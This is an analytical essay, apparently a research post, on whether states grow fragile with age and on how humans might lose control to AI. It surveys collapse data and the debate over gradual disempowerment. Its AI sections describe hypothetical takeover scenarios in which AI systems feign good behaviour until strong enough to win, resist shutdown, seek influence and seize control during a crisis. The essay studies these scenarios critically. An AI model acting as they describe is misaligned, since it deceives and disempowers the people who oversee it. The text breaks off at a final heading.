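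There is also a bias in the other direction, because fragile states tend to end sooner and leave the sturdy ones behind. On his blog Noahpinion (2014), the economist Noah Smith asks whether the long survival of the United States shows that it is especially resilient, and compares a wall that has withstood 200 cannonballs with one that has withstood two. Suppose that half of all states are fragile, with a hazard of 1 per cent a year, and half are sturdy, with a hazard of 0.25 per cent. The average hazard starts at about 0.63 per cent. After two centuries most of the fragile states have gone, and the average among the survivors is about 0.39 per cent, even though no state has become stronger. This effect could hide real ageing in Arbesman's and Ciliberti's empires, and could also explain why the risk in the 2023 study stopped rising after two centuries.

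If the risk of a state ending does rise with age, the reason may be that new states start with an advantage, rather than that states decay from some normal level of health. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) quotes Scheffer and colleagues' conclusion that new states seem to have "some benefit of youth". A founder who has just beaten all his rivals has an experienced army and few enemies left, and his successors may lose that advantage.

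### What counts as a birth or a death

All of these results depend on dates that historians dispute. Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, says that his dates summarise expert opinion and that experts rarely define what they mean by the end of a state. He left out 30 polities because their dates were too uncertain or they might not have been states. These include Elam, in what is now Iran, and Venice, which are both among the five longest-lived empires in Ciliberti's data. The two researchers therefore disagree about some of the cases that matter most for judging what happens to very old states.

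Researchers also have to decide when one state becomes another. Ciliberti treats the Roman and Byzantine empires as a single state but counts each Chinese dynasty separately. The end of the Byzantine state could be dated to 1204, when crusaders took Constantinople, or to 1453, when the Ottomans did. Scheffer and colleagues used a range of dates for such cases, but that doesn't show whether a change of dynasty ends a state.

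Kemp's database includes the complete collapse of governments, coups that replaced one ruling family with another, and Rome's change from republic to empire. These events probably have different causes. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a computer simulation of the Old World. About 30 per cent of the simulated states fell to internal crises, and growing neighbours annexed the rest. If real states ended in similar ways, a single curve of their life spans would combine the risk of decay with the risk of annexation by a stronger neighbour.

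Risk doesn't seem to change with age in the same way for all polities. *Cliophysics*, a study of political systems in modern Africa, found that in some countries the risk of a change of system was high at first, then steady, and then high again. The high early risk contrasts with the finding that young states are less likely to end. The two findings don't strictly conflict, because a change of political system is a much smaller event than the end of a state, but they are a reason not to assume that every kind of polity ages in the same way.

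Sudden ends leave better evidence than slow ones. Archaeologists can date the ash from a burned palace, and conquerors put up inscriptions, but people who move away from a city over two hundred years leave no such evidence. Kemp gives each state an end date even when it took decades to fall, and uses 1177 BC for the whole Bronze Age collapse. If we work only from such dates, every state appears to have ended abruptly.

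Officials and priests wrote most of the surviving texts, which adds to the problem. Kemp told Noema that much of the "Admonitions of Ipuwer", an Egyptian lament about social breakdown, expresses worry about poor people becoming richer. Such writers noticed when their own class lost its position but had little reason to record farmers gradually losing influence.

A list of life spans shows when states ended, so it also misses cases where rulers lost control of a state that survived. This omission matters more for the comparison with AI. The Merovingians would count as ruling the Franks until 751, and Japan's emperors would not appear to have lost anything. If people lost control of states that went on growing, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, the list would not show it, because no state would have ended.

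### Slower recovery in Pueblo societies

A better way to detect accumulated weakness is to look for it before a society ends. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021) did this for maize farmers in what is now the southwestern United States, in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*. They relied on critical slowing down, the idea that a system close to a tipping point takes longer to recover from a disturbance.

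Suppose a drought disrupts village life, and a fifth of the disruption carries over from each year to the next. Less than 1 per cent is left after three years. If four fifths carries over instead, about half is left after three years, and the next drought may come before village life has recovered. Each year then resembles the previous one more closely, which statisticians measure as autocorrelation. The swings also get larger, because new disruptions add to what remains of old ones.

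Nobody can measure how content these farmers were, so the researchers used the number of trees felled for building each year as a proxy. The outermost ring of an old roof beam can show the exact year the tree was cut. The record runs from about AD 500 to 1300 and contains five transformations, in which building declined sharply and people usually then adopted new settlements, pottery and ways of life. For each period before a transformation, Scheffer and colleagues removed the long-term trend and calculated the autocorrelation in a moving window, usually of 60 years.

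Autocorrelation and the size of the swings both rose before four of the five transformations. The researchers compared the real series with 1,000 randomised versions of each and estimated that such a pattern had about a 0.4 per cent probability of appearing by chance.

They also had a yearly estimate of how much land was suitable for growing maize. Runs of poor years occurred throughout the record, usually without ending a period. The first two periods did end in poor years, but people had survived worse ones earlier in the same periods. The third ended before the great drought of the mid-twelfth century began. Similarly severe weather therefore had very different effects at different times, as one would expect if these societies had become more fragile.

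The last transformation came in the late thirteenth century, when all the remaining farmers left the Four Corners region, where Utah, Colorado, Arizona and New Mexico now meet. This time there was no clear sign of slower recovery beforehand, but the climate turned sharply worse. Scheffer and colleagues attribute the departure to outside factors, including the climate and pressure from other peoples. But the final period was short, so there may have been warning signs that didn't show up in so few years of data.

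This study is stronger evidence of accumulation than the life spans, because the researchers measured a change within the same societies over time. The absence of short-lived states from the data can't explain that change. But tree felling is an indirect measure of social stability, and the researchers chose the date of each collapse by eye. They also looked only at periods that ended in a transformation, so the study can't show how often slower recovery happens in societies that then recover. One would need to know that to use slower recovery as a warning.

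### Kemp's account of hollowed-out states

In *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp gives his own explanation of why states become fragile. He calls states and empires "Goliaths" because they rest on violence and are weaker than they look. In his view, they can form only where rulers can see, steal and store resources such as grain, a few people can control the best weapons, and the population has nowhere else to go, as in Egypt, where desert surrounds the Nile valley.

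People who rise to the top of such a system compete for status and take more and more from everyone else. They become preoccupied with keeping power, so they respond badly to rebellions, droughts and other shocks. Shocks of similar size may have struck many times before, but the state is now less able to absorb them.

Noema describes Kemp's example of Çatalhöyük, a settlement of thousands of people that arose in Turkey about 9,000 years ago. For about a thousand years its houses were of similar size, and men and women ate the same food and did the same work. Then house sizes began to diverge, and by one estimate inequality doubled in three centuries. A few centuries later the settlement was empty. Çatalhöyük had no kings or tax collectors, so it is an odd model for the fall of states. It also ended slowly, and it is hard to say what the final shock was.

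Kemp reports that signs of growing inequality, such as larger houses and richer graves for a few people, came before almost every decline. This alone doesn't show that inequality caused the declines. If inequality was growing in most states most of the time, it would come before nearly all declines even if it caused none of them. Kemp would also need to show that inequality grew less in similar states that survived.

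His publisher, Penguin Random House, lists among the book's findings that more democratic societies tend to be more resilient. Richard Blanton and his colleagues compared thirty premodern states, and their results give this claim little support. The main policies of the well-governed states lasted only slightly longer than those of the autocratic ones.

States lasted 326 years on average, but empires of more than a million square kilometres lasted only 155, according to a passage from Kemp's book that Kilian (2025) quotes in *The Cost of Greatness*. If size protected states from shocks, the largest should have lasted longest. Kemp can explain the difference by saying that big empires extract more and decay faster. But they are also harder to hold together, and some conquerors' empires broke up when heirs divided them, which can happen without inequality building up over a long time.

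Kemp extends the theory to AI companies with what he calls the "Silicon Goliath". He regards data as a new lootable resource. Intelligence agencies collect it for surveillance, and companies gather it from the internet to train AI systems, which speed up the rest of the global economy, including the search for fossil fuels. According to Noema, he thinks algorithmic systems could crush democracy and freedom. He also complains that the people who build AI say it could wipe out humanity while lobbying governments against regulating it.

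The analogy works better for control than for theft. A farmer goes hungry when the king takes his grain, but a writer whose work a company copies still has the work, though perhaps fewer customers. The companies are more like a ruler who controls something that others need and can't easily get elsewhere. But Kemp's evidence of collapse comes from states that ruled territory and taxed farmers, so we can't use it to estimate how long an AI company would last or to show that it would weaken as its power grew.

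Reviewers have generally liked the book but doubted its sweep and its remedies. Kilian finds its arguments persuasive but values it less for "the absolute accuracy of its analysis" than for its power to change how readers see their own society. Ed Simon, in the *New York Times*, compared it to the economist Thomas Piketty "filtered through *Mad Max: Fury Road*". Henry Wismayer, who interviewed Kemp for Noema, told him that his proposals, which include citizen juries and a limit of $10 million on personal wealth, were beginning to sound like a "Rousseauvian fever-dream". None of these criticisms addresses the statistical problem that the data don't yet establish that states age, which a theory of ageing depends on.

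### How many causes a rising risk implies

In Kemp's theory, drought, invasion and revolt can each trigger the collapse of a weakened state, but the weakness has something close to a single cause, which is rulers who dominate and extract from their subjects. Their rule leads to inequality, rivalry within the elite and bad decisions. Preventing that weakness would protect the state from every trigger, as it would have protected the kingdom that a civil war left exposed to both drought and invasion.

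In the 2023 study, Kemp and his co-authors suggest four things that might wear states down: environmental damage, growing inequality, extractive institutions, and the rising complexity that Joseph Tainter blamed. They don't rank the four, and they allow that several may act together. The Pueblo study comes closer to describing causes that reinforce each other. As villages grew, farmers had to walk further to their fields and harvested less per person. Violence then made distant fields dangerous and drove people to crowd together for safety, which worsened the shortage of nearby land.

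Life spans can't show whether states end from one root cause or several, because the hazards from separate causes add up. If invasion, drought and epidemics end 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 per cent of states a year, the total is 0.5 per cent, which a single cause could also produce. A hazard that rises by 0.4 percentage points over two centuries could come from one growing weakness, or from four that each add 0.1. The weakness might not even lie within the state. Harper cites Anders Sandberg's argument that civilisations don't age but can change their surroundings in ways that endanger them. In Peter Heather's account, the Romans did something like this when their wars and trade strengthened the peoples beyond the frontier.

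To count the causes, researchers would have to measure inequality, harvests, taxes and enemies separately, both in states that fell and in similar states that survived. Kemp hopes to add the proposed causes of each state's end to his database and to distinguish real collapses from changes of leadership.

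## Single-failure and diffuse accounts of losing control to AI

A loss of control to AI could be sudden or gradual, and either kind could have one cause or many, which gives four kinds of threat model.

| | One main cause | Several causes |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | A misaligned AI system seizes power | Failures spread through connected automated systems |
| Slow | People lose bargaining power because nobody needs their labour | Human influence erodes in the economy, the state and culture together |

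"Fast" here means that the loss would be over before a government could debate and pass a law to stop it. "Slow" means that people would have years to act, even if they failed to use them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, notes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that "gradual" is relative to the standard takeover story. A gradual loss could still be very quick by the standards of Roman history.

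A threat model has one main cause if preventing that cause would prevent the loss of control, and everything else the loss requires is an ordinary feature of the world, such as computers that share a network. All four kinds of threat model have the same cause if it is described broadly enough, since all of them require AI. The classification is useful only if the causes are described more narrowly, for example as a flaw in one system's goals.

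Some surveys of AI risk already keep the two distinctions apart. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) separates misuse and misalignment from systemic risks, which arise when AI becomes part of larger social and economic systems. It divides systemic risks into decisive and accumulative ones, so a risk can come from a whole system and still happen suddenly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. Chin also classifies every risk by whether anyone intends it, whether it involves one agent or several, and whether its causes form a simple chain or feed back on each other.

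### A system that seizes power

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the best-known case in 2003. Someone gives a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Even without any hostility to people, the system has reason to stop them from switching it off, since it could then make no more paperclips, and to turn the atoms in their bodies into paperclips. Bostrom argues more generally that almost any final goal gives a capable system reasons to protect itself and acquire resources.

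In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom suggested that an AI system with bad goals would behave well until it was strong enough to win. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes how the system could then take over computers, become more capable, and use its new abilities to gain control of factories and power grids. Each gain would leave people with fewer ways to intervene. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on these dangers, expects the end to be very quick. In a 2022 essay, he imagined microscopic machines that spread unnoticed and then killed everyone within the same second.

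In this account, the loss of control has one main cause, the system's wrong goals, because a system with the right goals would do none of these things, however many factories it ran. The account also assumes that the system becomes enormously powerful. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of human disempowerment require extremely strong AI, and considers the case for expecting such strength speculative.

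Some takeover scenarios depend less on a single flaw. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes a series of factors that each make the situation a little worse. He says that removing almost any one of them would still leave some risk.

### People whose labour nobody needs

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) describes a slow loss of control with one main cause. A large company first stops hiring junior staff because AI does their work more cheaply, then replaces managers and eventually executives. Once most companies have done this, employees can no longer gain anything by striking or resigning. Governments and companies then earn their money from AI, so they gain little by paying for the schools and hospitals that keep a population productive. The title refers to the "resource curse", in which some governments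 that live off oil neglect their people.

Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone planning it or any AI system disobeying anyone. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, points out in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that it would leave power with a fairly small number of owners, executives and officials, without any of them having to seize it. Most people would then have lost control, even though humanity as a whole would not have.

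If AI made people's work more valuable instead of replacing it, employers would keep competing for staff and the process Drago and Laine describe would not start. But losing bargaining power is enough by itself to disempower people only if they owe their rights to being useful. Citizens who still had an effective vote could tax the AI companies and share the money, so the account also needs elections to become ineffective. It still has one main cause if elections weaken because governments no longer need their citizens, but two joint causes if they weaken for unrelated reasons.

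### Failures that spread

On 6 May 2010, American share prices that were already falling dropped a further 5 or 6 per cent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. According to the regulators' report, one automated program was selling a very large number of futures contracts at a rate that depended on trading volume. Other programs bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to each other, which raised trading volume and made the first program sell faster. None of the programs had to malfunction for prices to collapse. A five-second automatic pause was enough to stop the fall in the futures market.

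A cascade of failures could make people lose control only if it involved systems that ran much more than a market. Suppose a cyberattack cuts the power to a region where AI manages fuel deliveries, hospitals and the police. The delivery system sends fuel to the wrong places because it operates as if the traffic lights still worked. Hospital generators run out, crowds gather, and the system that directs the police treats them as a riot. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how such failures could compound. As the first systems fail, they push others further from the conditions they were trained for, and those begin to fail too.

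Making one of these systems more reliable would help only a little. Weakening the links between the systems might help more, as it might when damage spreads between a state's trade, taxes and army. But it is hard to see how a cascade alone could make people lose control permanently. The machines would have broken down and nobody else would have taken charge, so the survivors could repair the machines or do without them.

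### Erosion in several institutions

Kulveit and colleagues describe the fourth kind, in which each loss of influence makes the others harder to resist. Suppose a bank lets AI decide who gets loans, a ministry uses AI to draft laws, and a newspaper replaces its reporters with AI. Voters who dislike the bank's decisions can ask for a new law, but the ministry's AI drafts it from evidence that other AI systems have prepared, and the newspaper no longer has reporters who might notice the draft's flaws.

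In a May 2025 list of research projects, Raymond Douglas, who wrote the original paper with Kulveit and colleagues, rejected some readers' view that this account also has a single cause, competition between companies and between states. He thinks societies already contain patterns of behaviour that spread their own influence, sometimes without any competitive pressure. Technology can also make people self-destructive without giving anyone an advantage, as certain drugs do. If he is right, a world government that ended harmful competition would solve only part of the problem.

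Davidson's objections suggest a different single cause. He thinks people who kept their wealth would probably keep their influence over culture too, because AI systems would have to produce what those people wanted to buy. Cultural disempowerment would then depend on economic disempowerment, and the account would be much closer to Drago and Laine's. But wealthy people can still adopt ideas that harm them. If their culture led them to hand their decisions to machines, they could lose their wealth as well, which is some reason to treat culture as a separate cause.

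### Kasirzadeh's two hypotheses

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, contrasts two hypotheses about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity could never recover. Under the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. The hypotheses differ in the number of causes as well as in speed. Kasirzadeh traces decisive catastrophes to one superintelligent system whose influence reaches almost everything, and accumulative ones to many AI systems that each disrupt part of society.

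Kasirzadeh argues against a passage in *The Precipice* (2020), where the philosopher Toby Ord wrote that an existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". Ord meant a single event, not several that add up to something bad. Kasirzadeh takes this as a typical statement of the view that such catastrophes are sudden. But Ord's definition may be compatible with a slow one. If people gradually lost the ability to recover, the decisive moment would be the last point when they could still have recovered, and it might pass without anyone noticing. Kasirzadeh herself notes that Ord described climate change as a gradual process, in contrast to nuclear war.

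Her own example is a "perfect storm" in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals steal people's identities by hacking smart mirrors and refrigerators, small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens, and governments watch their citizens constantly. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

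Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets that AI had already destabilised, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order. More AI systems fail, including some in healthcare and communications. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Kasirzadeh concludes that recovery would be extremely difficult and that the collapse could be irreversible.

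The crises in Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm" are reinforcing causes, although the phrase suggests that they coincide by chance. Disinformation makes the riots harder to calm, and market manipulation makes the blackouts more expensive.

The final attack makes the ending sudden, but whether it also makes the account partly decisive depends on what a smaller trigger would have done. If an ordinary storm or bank failure would have brought down the world of 2040, the attack explains only when the collapse happened. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis needs something like this, and she writes that a modest disturbance could be enough once society is fragile. But simultaneous blackouts on three continents are not modest, and would have been a disaster in 2020 too. Her scenario shows how accumulated damage could make a large shock worse, but not that it could make a small one fatal. A stronger example would end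 with a shock that the world had survived before, as the Hittites had probably survived an earlier drought.

To the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects, Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more closely connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 turned from a local health crisis into a global one. The pandemic is good evidence that a collapse could spread everywhere, but it gives little reason to think the collapse would be permanent. Most economies recovered within a few years, helped by vaccines that researchers in several countries had developed together.

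Her ending also differs from the one Kulveit and colleagues fear, in which the economy could keep growing without people. A world without power grids would need human labour again, and people might regain some of the bargaining power they had lost to automation.

Kasirzadeh recommends controlling advanced AI centrally to prevent decisive risks, much as existing rules limit the spread of nuclear weapons, and having many separate regulators share what they find to address accumulative risks. Safeguards against one risk can increase another. Douglas guesses that moving all AI development into one national laboratory would probably reduce racing, and therefore the risk of misalignment, but might make a coup more likely. He also thinks citizens would be more likely to lose power to the state.

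### Scenarios that mix the kinds

In *What failure looks like*, posted in March 2019, Christiano described two ways AI could go wrong. He thought a single malicious system taking its creators by surprise was probably the wrong picture.

In the first, civilisation goes out "with a whimper". AI is much better at pursuing goals that people can measure than goals they can't. A police force that wants less reported crime ends up suppressing complaints, and a company that wants profit ends up manipulating its customers. Investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies, but their advisers only make them believe they have influence. For a while people notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to correct, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

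This account is better described as having one main cause, even though the loss is slow and affects many institutions, as in the fourth kind. The same fault appears in each institution, so a way to train AI on what people actually want would improve the police, the companies and the advisers together.

In Christiano's second scenario, which ends "with a bang", developers keep whichever systems perform well in training. A system that seeks influence will also perform well, because good performance leads people to use it more widely, so tests may not distinguish it from a system that does what the developers intended. Influence-seeking systems cooperate until society depends on them so heavily that it couldn't recover if many failed together. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack starts a cascade of failures, and these systems stop cooperating because they now gain more by controlling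 what comes afterwards.

The loss is fast, but it happens only if society depends on AI, some systems seek influence, and a shock occurs. Influence-seeking systems also explain why people couldn't simply repair the damage, which an ordinary cascade does not. Christiano adds a version without a visible disaster, in which military leaders give an order and find that it has no effect. They would be in much the same position as the last Merovingian kings. Christiano also expected that if AI improved fast enough, the failure would happen inside a laboratory before society had adopted AI widely, so events would look more like the story of a single system. The same fault could therefore lead to different kinds of loss, depending on how fast AI improves.

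A small group of people could also use AI to seize power. A coup today needs soldiers and officials to obey, and it fails if enough of them refuse. If AI systems that obeyed the plotters did those jobs, nobody would be left to refuse. The seizure would be quick and have an obvious culprit, as in Bostrom's takeover, except that the culprit would be a group of people rather than an AI. But it might be possible only because the government had already automated its army and civil service, perhaps just to save money. In that case, the plot and the automation would be joint causes.

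A coup would leave some people in control, though everyone else might lose as much influence as in a takeover by machines. Davidson thinks the difference between the two matters a great deal. He can imagine all humans losing power even if engineers solved technical alignment, but he guesses this is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He sees gradual disempowerment mainly as a useful way to look at those two dangers.

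Douglas, by contrast, thinks gradual disempowerment makes a takeover more likely. He and Owen Cotton-Barratt describe a mechanism in *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* (2025), which Douglas signed "Raymond D". They start with a city that falls under the control of organised crime. The criminals intimidate witnesses and corrupt the police, which makes their next crimes easier. A threat of this kind can damage people's ability to understand a problem, agree on a response, or carry it out. The damage is usually broad, so it also exposes them to other threats, just as HIV leaves patients vulnerable to infections that would otherwise be minor.

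Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 2 per cent chance each year that misaligned AI attempts a takeover, and that one attempt in ten succeeds while people can still respond well. The risk of a successful takeover is then 0.2 per cent a year, or about 6 per cent over thirty years. If erosion had already weakened people so much that half of all attempts succeeded, the risk would be 1 per cent a year, or about 26 per cent over thirty years. Most of that risk would come from the erosion, since the machines would be no more dangerous than before, but anyone who investigated a successful takeover would find a misaligned system.

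Davidson argues that a slow loss of control might not stay slow, because it needs AI that is somewhat misaligned but not actively seeking power, and he doubts that AI would remain in that state for long. Companies would set millions of very fast AI systems to work on alignment. If those systems were aligned enough to help, each improvement would make the next easier and the slow loss might stop, but systems misaligned enough to sabotage the work would create the danger of an ordinary takeover. Davidson accepts that AI could stay between these two states, for instance if companies knew how to build truthful systems but customers preferred flattering ones.

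### Questions to ask of any scenario

Accounts of losing control to AI differ in whether removing one element would prevent the loss. In Bostrom's story, removing the bad goal would prevent it. Keeping human soldiers would stop a coup that depends on an automated army, even if nobody could prevent the plot. If there are several redundant causes, removing one of them would not be enough. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the answer depends on how early somebody acts. Honest media might do far more good in 2030 than during the blackouts.

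Another question is whether any actor intends the loss of control. Chin avoids the term "threat model" for AI risks because it suggests an attacker, and some risks have none. Plotters and power-seeking systems intend the outcome, whereas the companies in *The Intelligence Curse* only want to reduce their costs. Intent also affects the first question, because an opponent who finds one route closed will look for another, so removing a single element works less well against a plan than against an accident. When there is no opponent, nobody tries to get around the remedy, but there is also no one to arrest, and the people who cause the harm may sincerely deny causing any.

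Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt expect the last chance to reverse a loss of control to AI to come well before the loss is complete, while people still have considerable power but the amount they need to contain the problem is growing faster. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety, Christiano placed it at the point when people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI employees. By then they would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change.

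The point of no return is easier to identify in hindsight. In 468 the Eastern Roman emperor sent a huge fleet to recover Carthage from the Vandals, who destroyed much of the fleet with fireships. Peter Heather regards this defeat as the end of the Western Empire's last real chance of survival, eight years before Odoacer deposed Romulus Augustulus.

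## The argument for gradual disempowerment, premise by premise

Kulveit and colleagues set out their argument as six claims. They call an economy, a state or a culture "aligned" to the degree that it gives people what they want, borrowing the word that engineers use for AI systems. Slightly shortened, the claims are:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly produce outcomes that people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
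2. Two things keep them that way. People steer them on purpose, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and the institutions need people's labour and thought.
3. If institutions came to need people less, both kinds of influence would weaken, and outcomes might drift away from what people want.
4. Where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
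5. The institutions depend on one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they drift far enough, especially together, people will probably lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and may become unable even to keep themselves alive.

The last claim is the conclusion and the others are its premises. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that today's institutions serve people well enough for things to get much worse, not that these institutions are just. The premises describe what would happen if institutions needed people less, so the conclusion also depends on the assumptions that AI will replace people on a large scale and that people won't stop or reverse the process in time. Kulveit and colleagues argue for both assumptions, but critics have attacked them.

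### Wages and customers

Most of the argument depends on implicit alignment, the tendency of institutions to serve people because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. This tendency is easy to overlook because nobody has seen an economy or a state without it.

Most economic activity consists of people making things for other people. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with a cup of coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas work mostly for their own pay, yet together they supply coffee to strangers, who can afford it because they work for pay too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and pay for labour has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century.

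If AI did most work more cheaply than people, wages would largely disappear and firms would produce for whoever still had money. People would also lose the influence they exert deliberately through strikes and boycotts. Strikes would achieve nothing because machines could do the strikers' jobs, and boycotts would hardly matter because the customers would have little to spend.

Earlier machines took over only narrow tasks, so they did not have this effect. A calculator does arithmetic, but a person has to know what to calculate. AI can increasingly do both. Firms would have strong reasons to switch, since they can copy an AI system, run it all night and pay no minimum wage or social security contributions. Expectations could speed up the change. If students expect AI to take over translation, fewer will train as translators, which will give clients more reason to use AI.

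Rising wages today would not refute the argument, because wages might later collapse with little warning. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model, inspired by the work of the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise while machines take over the first tasks and then collapse before machines have taken over all of them.

Tom Davidson objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that wages are not people's only income. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. If they did earn wages, companies could copy them until competition pushed their pay down to the cost of the computers they ran on, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could also tax whatever they earned. Davidson expects this to produce extreme inequality, but he does not expect humans as a whole to lose their economic power.

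Jan Kulveit answered in the comments that income from property depends on a state that enforces property rights, so more would depend on the state. A co-author added that a worker who loses her savings can still earn, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. Kulveit also doubts that income in somebody's name gives that person control. British tax officials still collect revenue for His Majesty, but the king has long had little say in how the government spends it.

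To reduce people's dependence on the state, Davidson suggests that the government use taxes on AI to give everyone a sum to invest, and allow them to spend only the returns. This would be safer than an annual benefit, because governments usually find it harder to seize property than to cut a payment. But the investments would still depend on the courts for protection. Davidson is right that the end of wages need not make humanity as a whole poor. But most people own little capital, so whether they became poor would depend on the state.

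### Ideas and the people who carry them

Kulveit and colleagues think of culture as a population of ideas, customs and stories that compete to spread. Some spread because they help the people who adopt them, as recipes and crafts do, and others because they exploit human weaknesses. In the past, even the exploitative ones needed living people to carry them, so a community that adopted a very harmful idea tended to fail, and the idea disappeared with it. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade sex, had several thousand members in nineteenth-century America and now have a handful. Their rule could survive only while outsiders kept joining.

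If AI wrote, spread and responded to most of what a culture contains, an ideology could ruin its human followers and still survive. People learned to distrust spam slowly, and faster cultural change would give them less time to learn to resist a harmful idea.

The paper's example of an idea that spreads through machines is Sydney, a moody and sometimes manipulative persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and newspapers wrote about it, so descriptions of Sydney entered the training data of later models. Meta's Llama 3.1 could adopt the persona after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and people spread it because it amused or alarmed them. The case shows that machines can help preserve a cultural pattern, but here the process still depended on human interest.

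Davidson thought wealth would protect people's influence over culture. Kulveit replied that culture largely determines what people want. He pointed to anonymous Twitter accounts whose owners have almost no money but, in his view, influence what Elon Musk thinks. Davidson answered that humans would own the AI systems that produced culture. But owners compete for attention, and many people already publish clickbait that they would not want their children to read.

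A commenter on Davidson's post raised a different doubt, arguing that the court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, who attacked its privileges, because nobody equally witty was flattering it. AI could make wit plentiful. Even if groups that wanted to keep people in charge paid for only 1 per cent of all content, theirs might be about as entertaining as the rest, and audiences could choose it. If so, it would matter much less that machines produced most of the culture. This assumes that people would prefer the content that was better for them, and their habits on social media give some reason to doubt that.

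### Taxes, soldiers and officials

A state needs people to pay taxes, serve in the army and police, and run its offices. Even a dictator can't antagonise the security forces too much, because they might overthrow him or refuse to fire on a crowd. Judges and clerks also use their own judgement when applying a harsh law.

Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to want AI in these jobs because it would remove these limits. An AI official would not take bribes, build a personal following or refuse an order on grounds of conscience. Automated surveillance could find the organisers of a protest before it began. Governments might also fear falling behind their rivals if they hesitated. A state funded by AI profits would resemble the oil-rich states that can neglect their people. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to advise them on which laws to pass, draft those laws and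 explain existing law.

Davidson sees nothing wrong with this in itself. He writes that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that a government advised by well-aligned AI might carry out its citizens' wishes far better than one that relied on human officials. He compares leaving decisions to humans with leaving them to a ten-year-old. He objects instead that the argument rests on a confusion between doing the work and getting one's way, since a taxi passenger can choose the destination without driving.

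Kulveit replied by asking whom the AI would be aligned to. If a government's AI systems served the state as an institution, the people at the top would merely approve what the systems had decided. If they served the president personally, the country would be moving toward dictatorship, which officials and citizens would fight. Davidson asked why leaders wouldn't notice that they were losing power and change the systems' goals, and why AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, which include protecting its people.

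Davidson is right that a government does not lose control by delegating work to AI, as long as it can still replace the AI. Kulveit and colleagues fear that governments would lose this ability once no human official knew how to do the work. Both sides agree that one possible remedy is to give each citizen an AI system that represents their political interests. They disagree more about whether companies and governments would have any reason to provide it.

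### How damage passes from one system to another

People normally rely on each system to correct the others, as when governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that damage to one system can also spread to others through these connections, and that using one system to protect another can weaken the first.

Suppose AI takes over most of a country's office work and wages fall. Parliament taxes the AI companies and pays every adult an allowance, which keeps people comfortable for some years. But citizens now depend on the government for income, and it no longer needs their taxes. If a region rebelled, the government could cut the allowance there, and residents could not respond by withholding taxes or going on strike.

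The AI companies now supply nearly all the government's revenue. When they ask for looser rules on AI-written news and AI companions, ministers agree because they can't risk losing that revenue. The companies also own the main social networks. After ten years, most people get their news and much of their companionship from systems whose owners profit from further automation. Few voters object when the government automates its own offices. No large party wants to limit AI in the industries that still employ people, so wages fall again.

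In this example, falling wages made the state less dependent on its citizens, its dependence on companies led it to protect culture less, and the change in culture removed the opposition to further job losses. The allowance was sensible, and without it people would have been poor much sooner. But it left them with only the government's goodwill to protect them. Other remedies have similar drawbacks. A state that protected its citizens from harmful AI content would gain power over what they could read, and giving voters more direct power over the state would expose it more to whatever had influenced them.

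Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry as a precedent, because for decades it used its profits to influence both governments and public attitudes. Tobacco's later history supports their argument less well, because doctors, campaigners and courts eventually prevailed, and the share of American adults who smoke fell from over 40 per cent in the 1960s to little more than a tenth. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that these people's work and votes still mattered. Even so, the case shows that connections between systems can help correct a problem as well as spread it.

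One of the paper's authors argued, against Davidson, that a close connection between the economy and culture could just as easily make both go wrong. Davidson asked why three systems that start out healthy shouldn't keep one another healthy. Either outcome is possible. To show that damage would spread faster than repair, Kulveit and colleagues would need to estimate how strongly each system affects the others, which they haven't done.

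### Shell games

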